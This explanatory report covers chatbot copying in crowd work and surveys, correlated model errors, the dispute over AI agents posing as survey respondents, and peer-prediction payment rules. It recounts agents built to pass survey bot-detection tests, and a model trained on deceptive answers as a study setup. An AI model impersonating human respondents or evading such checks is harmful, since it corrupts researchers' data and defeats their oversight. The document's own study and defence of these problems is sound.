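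In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They flagged 46 of the 199 respondents as probable chatbot users, based on how they copied and pasted text or on their own admission. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the flagged respondents answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others answered "round" or "circle". Neither answer is wrong, but a majority vote would have chosen a different one in each group. When asked a more open question, whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. Alan Turing, the scientist named most often, got only six votes.

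Some of the differences between flagged and unflagged respondents may be due to the platforms they came from. Of the 46 flagged respondents, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the unflagged ones came from Prolific, a platform used mainly for research.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Workers do not all use the same chatbot, but different models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote can still select a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed existing records of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

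Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Both models and people would share more errors than if they picked at random, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

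*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated across 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between models was 0.77, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from research published in 2014, in which people answered different questions.

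*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt, a job that AI companies also give to people. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets that supply a reference choice for each pair. The first three rows below are measurements, and the last two are calculated from them.

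| | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one model | 92% | 71% |
| Average error correlation | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a majority of the three | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 98.2% | 79.6% |
| How often two of the models match | about 94% | about 84% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models' majority vote did slightly worse than the average model alone. Two workers who copied from different models there would give the same answer about 84% of the time, compared with 59% for independent workers of the same accuracy. About a quarter of the copiers' matching answers would be wrong, according to the reference choices.

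Hossain and colleagues estimate that the three models' votes on RewardBench are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the three Gemini models. Leading models and small open ones shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), but the small ones averaged only 66% accuracy, so a worker has little reason to consult them.

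Even in a very large collection of models, every model can fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the errors shared by each pair of models had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. No vote among chatbot users can return the right answer to problems like these, though the wrong answers may differ from one another because the problems were not multiple choice.

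Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam problems that all 37 of its models missed. On one problem, all 37 chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 did. The paper attributed this agreement to flaws in the test. Such flaws make the measured rates of shared error somewhat too high, but a few bad questions could not explain figures as large as Kim's or Hossain's.

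### Estimates from single tasks

How much this matters to a requester depends on how many workers consult a chatbot. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a program trained to recognise model-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that workers might be less tempted to use one for other tasks, since summarising is hard for a person and easy for a chatbot.

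They then turned to prevention. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, which a journal published in 2025, repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023. Among 168 workers who received no instructions about AI, the estimates came to 33–35%. The researchers next divided 720 workers among nine combinations of requests and obstacles:

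| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked directly not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut estimated use by over 40%. The actual level of use is uncertain because the estimate depends on the text-recognition program. In the group with no request or obstacle, 15.8% of workers admitted using ChatGPT. A stricter test, based on impossibly fast work and traces of ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, caught 10.9%. Workers' own reports are also unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 workers the stricter test caught had admitted using ChatGPT.

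Prevention also had a drawback. Workers who received the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even when the program classified the summaries as human-written.

Xu and Malkin found a much wider gap between platforms two years later. They flagged 8% of respondents to their basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups needed an approval rate above 98%. Pasting is imperfect evidence of chatbot use, because Marshall and colleagues saw Mechanical Turk workers paste in search results in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Some of the Mechanical Turk respondents may also have been working together, since 41% had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 other Prolific workers they asked to avoid AI, but the drop from four people to none could be due to chance.

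Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That figure is an upper limit on the share who copied from chatbots through the clipboard. Some answers left little doubt that a chatbot had written them, including one that read, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

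### A count from workers' own ChatGPT histories

Each of these estimates comes from a single task and infers chatbot use from indirect signs. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the chats themselves. The researchers started with 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. In July and August 2026, they asked these workers for their Prolific task records. They received records from 425 workers and could use those from 408, which covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

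The researchers first searched for messages that workers had sent to ChatGPT while a Prolific task was open, and found some in 1.76% of submissions. They then used a language model to classify each exchange by whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72–1.32%). The researchers detected no increase in this rate over the three years.

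Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but only 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users (5% of the group) accounted for 64% of all cases. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40%.

About half of the assisted submissions (52.6%) involved choices, ratings or other answers of a fixed type, which are the kinds of answers that requesters usually put to a vote. In 55.1%, ChatGPT supplied something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or an evaluation. (Some submissions involved several kinds of answer.)

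Workers took almost no financial risk by using AI. Requesters approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Among the assisted submissions that the researchers could confirm had broken an explicit ban on AI, 60 had reached a payment decision, and requesters paid for all of them.

The 1% figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because weekly ChatGPT users probably ask it for help more often than other workers do. It could also be too low, because 76.5% of the 408 also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers had no record of those chats. They also could not confirm that workers submitted what ChatGPT had written. To check the language model's decisions, the lead author judged a random 100 of the submissions that overlapped with a chat and reached the same decision on 88.

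People who give researchers their chat histories may also differ from people who refuse. Among the 767 donors, those who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not, which suggests that the second request did not select for heavier or lighter users. But the 767 were only 27% of the people eligible to donate. The donors had no particular reason to hide taking answers from ChatGPT, because the first study was about something else and the later consent form did not specifically mention linking the chat histories to the Prolific records.

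Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for AI use. Of those they asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study. The rest saw lists of statements, some of which included one about using AI, and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to AI use individually. Comparing the counts from lists with and without that statement gave an estimate of 14.2%.

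These answers are hard to reconcile with the chat histories. About 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a task, at least 43% of all workers would have done so. Some may have forgotten a single use, since the 408 averaged about 1,750 submissions each. The wording of the question may also matter. In another survey of about 800 Prolific participants, described by Stanford's business school, about a third said they had used a language model on open-ended questions.

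An average copying rate of 1% would do little damage to majority votes if the copying were spread evenly. About one in 3,400 three-person panels would contain two or more copied answers. If all the copying instead fell on one study in thirty, and made up 30% of the answers there, the average would still be 1%. Copied answers would then hold the majority on 22% of those studies' panels, or about one panel in 140 overall. The chat histories cover fewer than six submissions per study on average, too few to show which case is closer to the truth. The summarising experiments suggest that at least some tasks attract much more copying than others.

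### Fully automated respondents and the dispute over them

A program can also complete a whole survey without a person reading the questions. This matters for majority voting mainly because a program can submit many more answers than a person.

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built gave coherent survey answers and passed his quality checks. He called such agents a "potential existential threat" to online survey research. The result did not establish how many agents were completing surveys.

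In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to count such workers among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automation in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that the detected responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, whereas chatbots his team ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

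Prolific paid for the study, built the detection tool, and employs Gordon and one other author. According to Retraction Watch, the tool flagged all 125 test surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the study, objected that outsiders cannot check its claims because Prolific has not released the tool.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make a similar complaint about Westwood, that he withheld his code. They mainly argue that he treats three things as one: people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when given the link, and programs that operate on a platform as if they were members. A program of the last kind would have to build up a believable account history and avoid the platform's monitoring over many surveys, and nobody in this debate had shown one doing so.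 Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild formerly advised Prolific. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who have no stated ties to Prolific, first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one. On Prolific 6.0% failed, which was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. The rate ranged from 8.6% to 19.6% on five other platforms and was 41.0% among respondents recruited from Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed online were probably people, since someone at home can look up and paste an answer more easily than someone sitting with a research assistant.

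Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could pass their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen them. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in full, passed all four that it tried, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, while paying only $1.

The estimates vary so much mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
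|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first experiment | Workers who used a model to summarise | – | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | Summaries probably written by a model | 33–35% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 8% | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed a test for AI agents | 6.0% | 41.0% |
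| Gordon and colleagues | Fully automated respondents | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Researchers who counted agents found few on Prolific but serious problems on Mechanical Turk. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had inferred from unusual response times that there might be bots on Prolific. After a reply titled *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, they conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence was insufficient.

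Low counts in 2026 do not refute Westwood's warning, however, because it was about the future. The cost of running an agent protects surveys only while it exceeds what they pay. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### Labelling and AI-training work

Most of this evidence comes from surveys that pay everyone who completes them, so it does not measure what happens when pay depends on agreement. A worker on flat pay who copies from a chatbot saves effort but earns no more. Paying for agreement would give that worker another reason to copy, but it is unknown how many workers would respond to it.

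There is little evidence about how pay in general affects workers' use of language models. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more on tasks with higher rewards, but the reason may be that those tasks were harder or more tedious. Researchers at Columbia University and a partner institution have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, to test how payments and performance bonuses affect the use of bots and language models. They scheduled it to run until the end of 2026.

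No count comparable to the one from ChatGPT histories seems to exist for paid labelling and AI training. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, a survey of researchers, most of them in language technology. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 58 had used such work to evaluate models' outputs, 45 to label or code text and 38 to train models. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers in their data.

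That is the share of researchers who noticed a problem at least once, so it does not measure how many answers were affected. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI-written answers more often (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Among the 44, 14 had noticed that several workers gave very similar answers, which inflates agreement. Six had kept AI-written answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to answer parts of it.

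### When the model's answer is better than the worker's

A requester might not mind workers taking answers from a chatbot if it is right more often than they are, which is sometimes the case. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites a comparison by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers but not better than trained annotators, and one by Törnberg in which a later version beat both. In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that seemed to come from a model kept 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for those that seemed to come from people.

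Workers who use a chatbot are not always as accurate as the chatbot. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried passed a multiple-choice reading check from the drone survey, but only 67% of flagged respondents did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. The difference between platforms may also explain part of this gap.

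Even when workers do copy accurately, a better answer from each worker need not produce a better vote. Suppose that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and honest workers 80%, with independent errors:

| Source of the votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three workers who copy the chatbot | 90.0% |
| Three honest workers | 89.6% |
| One copier and two honest workers | 92.8% |
| Five honest workers | 94.2% |

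One answer copied from the chatbot makes a panel of three more accurate, because the chatbot is accurate and its errors differ from the workers'. A second copy undoes most of that gain, because the chatbot's answer then has two of the three votes and always wins. The argument for using the chatbot is stronger when workers are less accurate. If seven honest workers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87.4% of the time, and a single answer from the chatbot would be right more often than that.

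In that case, however, the requester could ask the chatbot directly, usually for less money, and count its answer as one vote instead of unknowingly paying for several copies of it.

Accuracy also doesn't matter when the requester wants people's opinions. When Xu and Malkin's survey asked how drone operators should handle respondents' data, 30% of unflagged respondents wanted it deleted, compared with 11% of flagged respondents. Rilla and colleagues warn that model-written answers can hide real disagreement because they vary less than people's answers and lean towards common views. A majority vote would make this worse because it discards minority answers.

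Copying causes a further problem when requesters hire people to evaluate AI systems. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, and found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked any mistake it shared with them as correct. Workers who copied their evaluations from a chatbot would introduce the same bias, and the requester would believe that people had checked the results.

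## Payment rules that give nothing for blind agreement

Output agreement pays the same for every match, whether the two workers read the question, ticked the same box without reading it or asked the same chatbot. Economists and computer scientists have tried to design rules that pay only for matches that come from reading. Most of these rules are forms of peer prediction, which scores workers against one another without known answers. Under the better ones, workers gain nothing by always giving the same answer. Copying from a shared source is harder to discourage, because it can produce more agreement than honest work does.

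### Paying for a prediction instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published version 2005), for ratings of products and sellers. Each worker gives only an answer. The requester works out what an honest worker with that answer would expect a peer to say, and pays the worker according to how accurate that forecast is. The payment formula is a proper scoring rule, so workers expect to earn the most when the forecast matches what they believe.

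Take the earlier example in which 30% of posts are harmful and workers miss most of the harm. A worker who has noticed harm should expect an honest peer to say "harmful" 32% of the time, and a worker who has noticed nothing should expect it 12% of the time. Suppose the requester counts the peer's answer as 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", and pays ten cents times (1 − the squared error of the forecast):

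| Worker's answer | Implied forecast of "harmful" | Pay if peer says "harmful" | Pay if peer says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 32% | 5.4 cents | 9.0 cents |
| "Harmless" | 12% | 2.3 cents | 9.8 cents |

A worker who has noticed harm now expects 7.8 cents for saying so and 7.4 cents for hiding it. A worker who has noticed nothing also does better by being honest (8.9 cents against 8.5), so honesty is an equilibrium.

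However, the requester has to know the 32% and the 12% before setting the payments. Workers can also still earn more by all answering "harmless" to every post without reading any. Each then gets 9.8 cents per post, while honest workers average 8.7. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two workers answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a higher-paying equilibrium in which the answers reveal nothing.

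*Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* adapts the method to pay workers for how well their answers predict the consensus of the other workers, so pay depends less on whether they are paired with a careless peer. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), a requester who lacks the necessary knowledge can ask the workers for it or give each worker many questions instead.

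### Asking workers what others will say

Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, each worker gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. Workers earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted, and they earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

In the example, 40% of workers label a harmful post "harmful". Those workers predict that 32% will do so and the rest predict 12%, for an average prediction of about 20%. "Harmful" is therefore twice as common as predicted and earns the higher reward, even though most workers said "harmless". On a harmless post, 5% say "harmful" against an average prediction of 13%, so "harmless" earns the higher reward. A majority vote would usually have returned "harmless" for both posts.

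Under this rule, workers earn the most in the equilibrium where they all answer honestly. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that this guarantee requires a very large number of workers on each question, and a requester who buys three or five answers has too few. A later version by Witkowski and Parkes works with small groups, but workers earn the maximum if they all give the same answer to every question. Shnayder and colleagues add that predictions are awkward to collect and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

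### Subtracting the matches that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh use many questions instead. In its simplest form, their rule for yes-or-no questions works as follows:

1. Give each worker several questions, at least one of which a peer also answers.
2. On a shared question, add one point if the two answers match.
3. Pick a different question that the worker answered and another that the peer answered. Subtract one point if those two answers match.
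4. Repeat this for the other shared questions, and pay an amount per point that is large enough to cover the effort of answering.

Answers to two different questions can match only by chance or because both workers favour the same answer. The subtraction therefore removes the matches that would have happened even if nobody had read the questions. Workers must not know who their peer is or which questions the requester will use in step 3.

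If "yes" and "no" are equally common among the true answers and honest workers are right 80% of the time, the average scores are:

| Strategies of the two workers | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one always "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
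| Both copy one model that is 80% accurate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule also deals with the always-"yes" script that beat honest workers when 90% of the true answers were "yes". In general, two honest workers with accuracy *p* score

2(2*p* − 1)² × (share of true answers that are "yes") × (share that are "no")

If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", an honest worker with 80% accuracy scores 0.065 on average, while the script scores 0. The disadvantage is that honest workers earn fewer points when one answer dominates, so the requester must pay more per point to make reading the questions worthwhile.

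In the harmful-post example, output agreement ranked workers by pay in the reverse order of their accuracy. The new rule puts them in the right order:

| Worker paired with an average honest peer | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "harmless" | 70.0% | 0 |
| Honest, notices 40% of harm | 78.5% | 0.05 |
| Honest, notices 90% of harm | 93.5% | 0.12 |

Dividing the reward can have the same effect as subtracting from it. The peer truth serum, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* describes as a generalization of output agreement, pays more for a match on a rare answer. If the reward is inversely proportional to how often honest workers give each answer, a match on "harmful" pays about 5.5 times as much as one on "harmless". That difference is enough to make a worker who has noticed harm report it.

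Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays any worker more. This holds even if workers differ in skill and change strategy from question to question. Honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if each question has some chance, however small, of being answered by a trusted worker with better than 50% accuracy. The requester does not need to know who the trusted workers are.

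These results hold on average, but individual scores vary a good deal. Over 20 shared questions, an honest worker with an average score of 0.18 has about a 15% chance of finishing with zero points or fewer. Requesters can reduce the variation by averaging over many pairs of different questions in step 3, and can avoid negative pay by adding a fixed amount to every score.

### Why the subtraction does not stop copying

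The proof assumes that a worker who makes no effort is right half the time, and that workers cannot collude because they don't know who their peers are. A chatbot breaks the first assumption by giving workers accurate answers for almost no effort, and makes the second irrelevant because its users give matching answers without any contact.

In the last row of the score table, two workers who copy the same model score 0.50, nearly three times as much as two honest workers. The copiers match on every shared question. Because the model's answers change with the question, they match on only half of the pairs of different questions, so they lose no more points than honest workers do.

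The rule subtracts 0.50 from everyone, so a copier's lead over an honest worker is the same as under output agreement. More accurate workers would not solve the problem, since an honest pair reaches 0.50 only if both are right every time.

Copying from different chatbots reduces the advantage but may not remove it. With two equally common choices and the match rates from Hossain and colleagues' safety comparisons, workers who copy from different models would score about 0.34, while equally accurate workers who answer independently would score about 0.09.

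### Questions with more than two answers

With more than two options, even honest workers can have a reason to misreport. Suppose workers label photographs as "monkey", "ape" or "leopard". Half the photographs show leopards, which everyone recognizes. The other half show monkeys or apes, which workers often confuse. Out of 100 photographs, two workers agree on "leopard" for 50, "monkey" for 15 and "ape" for 15, and disagree on the remaining 20.

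If the requester applies the subtraction rule to exact matches, the two honest workers score 0.80 − 0.375 = 0.425. If they instead agree to call every ape a monkey, they always match on shared photographs and match half the time on different ones. They then score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and earn more, even though their labels no longer distinguish apes from monkeys.

Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule called correlated agreement, which also counts some unequal answers as matches. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, the requester calculates

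Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(worker says *i* and peer says *j* on the same question) − P(*i*) × P(*j*)

A positive Δ means that the two answers occur together more often than they would by chance. The requester sets *S*(*i*, *j*) to 1 if Δ is positive and to 0 otherwise, and then scores the worker as before:

Score = *S*(answers to the same question) − *S*(answers to different questions)

In the example, Δ for "monkey" and "ape" is 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.04, so the pair counts as a match. Δ for "monkey" and "leopard" is 0 − 0.125, so they don't match. Honest workers now score 0.50 and gain nothing by merging "monkey" and "ape".

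The rule guarantees that no pair of strategies scores more on average than honesty, and that any strategy that ignores the question scores exactly zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness. Other strategies can tie with honesty as long as they use what the worker saw, so a worker who can tell a monkey from an ape earns nothing extra for doing so. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no rule of this form can guarantee more if the requester knows only which Δ values are positive.

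Grades are less of a problem than animal labels. On a five-point scale, a grade of 1 might count as matching 1 and 2, while a grade of 2 matches 1, 2 and 3, so the two grades are no longer interchangeable. A worker who merges them loses points.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how often such overlaps occur, using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The exact-match rule requires each answer to make every different answer by a peer less likely. This was true for about a third of the questions with three options and for none with four or five. Correlated agreement gave its weaker guarantee on all of these questions, and on roughly half, honesty paid strictly more than nearly every other strategy. The researchers had to assume that the students' grades were honest, and no student was paid under the new rule.

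The rule works with as few as two workers and three questions if the requester already knows which pairs of answers go together. Otherwise, the requester can split the questions in half and use the answers in each half to set the scoring for the other. This takes many more questions, and the bound on the number needed grows with the cube of the number of options, so going from two options to ten multiplies it by 125.

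### Coordinating on cheap signals

Xi Alice Gao, who led the Halloween experiment, raised a broader objection with Wright and Leyton-Brown in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016; journal version 2019). They argue that peer prediction assumes workers can learn only one thing about each question. But a student grading an essay's reasoning can also see how long it is. Length takes no effort to judge, looks the same to everyone, and may have little to do with quality. Workers can use such signals to agree on answers that still vary from one essay to the next.

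Suppose that answers based on a low-effort signal have the same statistical pattern as answers based on careful reading. A payment rule that uses only the answers then has to pay both equally. Careful reading takes more effort, so every worker is better off if they all use the low-effort signal. This applies to any rule that works without advance knowledge of how workers' observations are related, which includes nearly all practical rules.

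The theorem shows that such situations exist for every rule of this type, not that low-effort signals always earn more. Shnayder and colleagues accept the objection but show that correlated agreement resists it if the positive Δ values for careful answers add up to more than those for any low-effort signal. Essay length could have the smaller sum if students judge length differently or if careful graders agree closely. A shared chatbot is a much stronger low-effort signal because its users can agree perfectly. For two equally common answers, the sums are again 0.18 for careful answers and 0.50 for the chatbot's.

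In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) also treat chatbot answers as signals that take little effort to produce, and propose scoring workers only on agreement that a chatbot's answers do not explain.

### Random checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose a simpler remedy. The requester gets trusted answers to a random selection of questions and pays workers for matching them. On all other questions, everyone receives the same flat amount. A worker's pay then doesn't depend on what other workers do, so workers have no reason to coordinate their answers.

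Reading pays if the expected gain from being checked exceeds the cost of the effort:

Share of answers to check = cost of effort ÷ (expected check pay with effort − expected check pay without it)

Suppose reading a question is worth a worker's effort only if it adds at least one cent to their expected pay, and a correct answer to a checked question pays 20 cents. A careful worker is right 80% of the time and a guesser 50%, so reading adds six cents to the expected pay for a checked question. To make reading worthwhile, the requester needs to check at least one answer in six, or about 17%. Raising the reward to 60 cents lowers this to about 6%.

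Here, the requester needs more checks if the unchecked questions use peer prediction instead of flat pay. Suppose the unchecked questions pay 20 cents per point under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, and all workers can see an irrelevant feature that half the questions have. If they all base their answers on it, they score 0.50 on unchecked questions and are right half the time on checked ones, earning an average of 10 cents on either kind. Honest workers average 16 cents on checked questions and 3.6 cents on unchecked ones, minus one cent for effort. The requester has to check about 60% of answers for honesty to pay more.

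Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that checks with flat pay never require more checking than checks combined with peer prediction, provided the peer prediction rule meets one requirement. If there were no checks and workers didn't mind effort, using the low-effort signal would have to be an equilibrium that leaves workers better off than honesty. Under fairly general conditions, every practical peer prediction rule the researchers knew of met this requirement. Peer prediction rewards workers for staying with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the appeal of saving effort.

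The comparison counts checks but ignores workers' pay, because the researchers were thinking of grades and points, which cost nothing to give. A requester who pays in money might prefer a rule that needs more checks but lower wages. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as "very wasteful" at the scale required, though they left out the formal argument. The example above suggests that whether they are wasteful depends on how large a reward the requester can attach to each check.

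Random checks are also weak against accurate chatbots. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time in the example, reading adds only two cents to the pay for a checked question, and the requester has to check half the answers. If it is right 80% of the time, no amount of checking makes reading worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown note that a requester would not want workers to make an effort if the low-effort signal were perfectly accurate. But the requester would still want effort if the chatbot were only as accurate as the workers, because a majority vote does not make copied answers more accurate, and checking each worker's accuracy does not restore that benefit.

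### Paying workers to skip

Requesters can also use known answers to discourage guessing. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a rule under which workers may skip any question, and their pay depends on a few gold questions hidden among the rest. In one version with three gold questions, pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. Skipping leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who gets two right and skips the third earns 40 cents, and one who gets all three right earns 80.

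The requester chooses a confidence threshold *T*, and a correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/*T*. For a worker who is right with probability *p*, answering therefore multiplies the expected pay by *p*/*T*, which raises it only if *p* is greater than *T*. Doubling the pay corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is too low for yes-or-no questions because a worker's preferred answer always has at least an even chance of being right.

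Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that both makes workers answer exactly when their confidence is above the threshold and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted gold question wrong. With three yes-or-no gold questions and a maximum payment of 80 cents, a random guesser earns an average of 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds up separate rewards for each question. But a higher threshold increases the payment for skipping every question, which is 34 cents when the threshold is 75%.

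The rule also penalizes careful workers. A worker who is 90% sure of each of three gold answers has a 27% chance of earning nothing. The rule gives no reward for agreement, so workers who share a wrong answer to a gold question all lose their pay. But someone who copies from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time earns 58 cents on average, while a worker who answers everything and is right 80% of the time earns 41 cents.

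*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) describes a related design in which workers select every option they think possible. If one worker hesitates between "cheetah" and "leopard" and another between "cheetah" and "jaguar", their single votes might be "leopard" and "jaguar", but their lists would both include "cheetah". Each unnecessary option reduces the pay by a fixed percentage, and leaving out the right answer to any gold question reduces it to the minimum. The lists keep some of the uncertainty that a single vote hides, but this design also relies on known answers.

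### What happened when people were paid

Shah and Zhou tested their rule in preliminary paid experiments on Mechanical Turk, with more than 900 worker-task pairs. They report significantly fewer errors, often half as many or less, at the same or lower cost. Some of that improvement is to be expected when workers can skip the questions they find hardest, but skipping also leaves the requester with fewer answers.

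The evidence on peer prediction is mixed. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown review four experiments. People mostly answered honestly in three of them, but players coordinated in the fourth, the Halloween game. The experiments used different rules and tasks, so the three-to-one count is weak evidence about any particular rule. Shnayder and colleagues mention an on-campus experiment with the peer truth serum, but in 2016 they knew of no systematic study of peer prediction in large online courses. Their paper and Dasgupta and Ghosh's establish what the rules do in theory, but neither reports paying workers under them.

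Random checks have a longer practical record. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system combining them with a constant reward worked well over three years in a large class where students graded one another. But those students worked for marks, and their teaching assistants could supply the trusted grades. All of these trials also predate ChatGPT, so none of them shows how paid workers respond when they can easily agree by using a chatbot.

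### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have since applied peer prediction to language models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a separate, often much smaller model to make the predictions. An answer scores well if seeing it helps the small model predict another model's answer:

Score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

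An answer that carries no information leaves the prediction unchanged and scores zero.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

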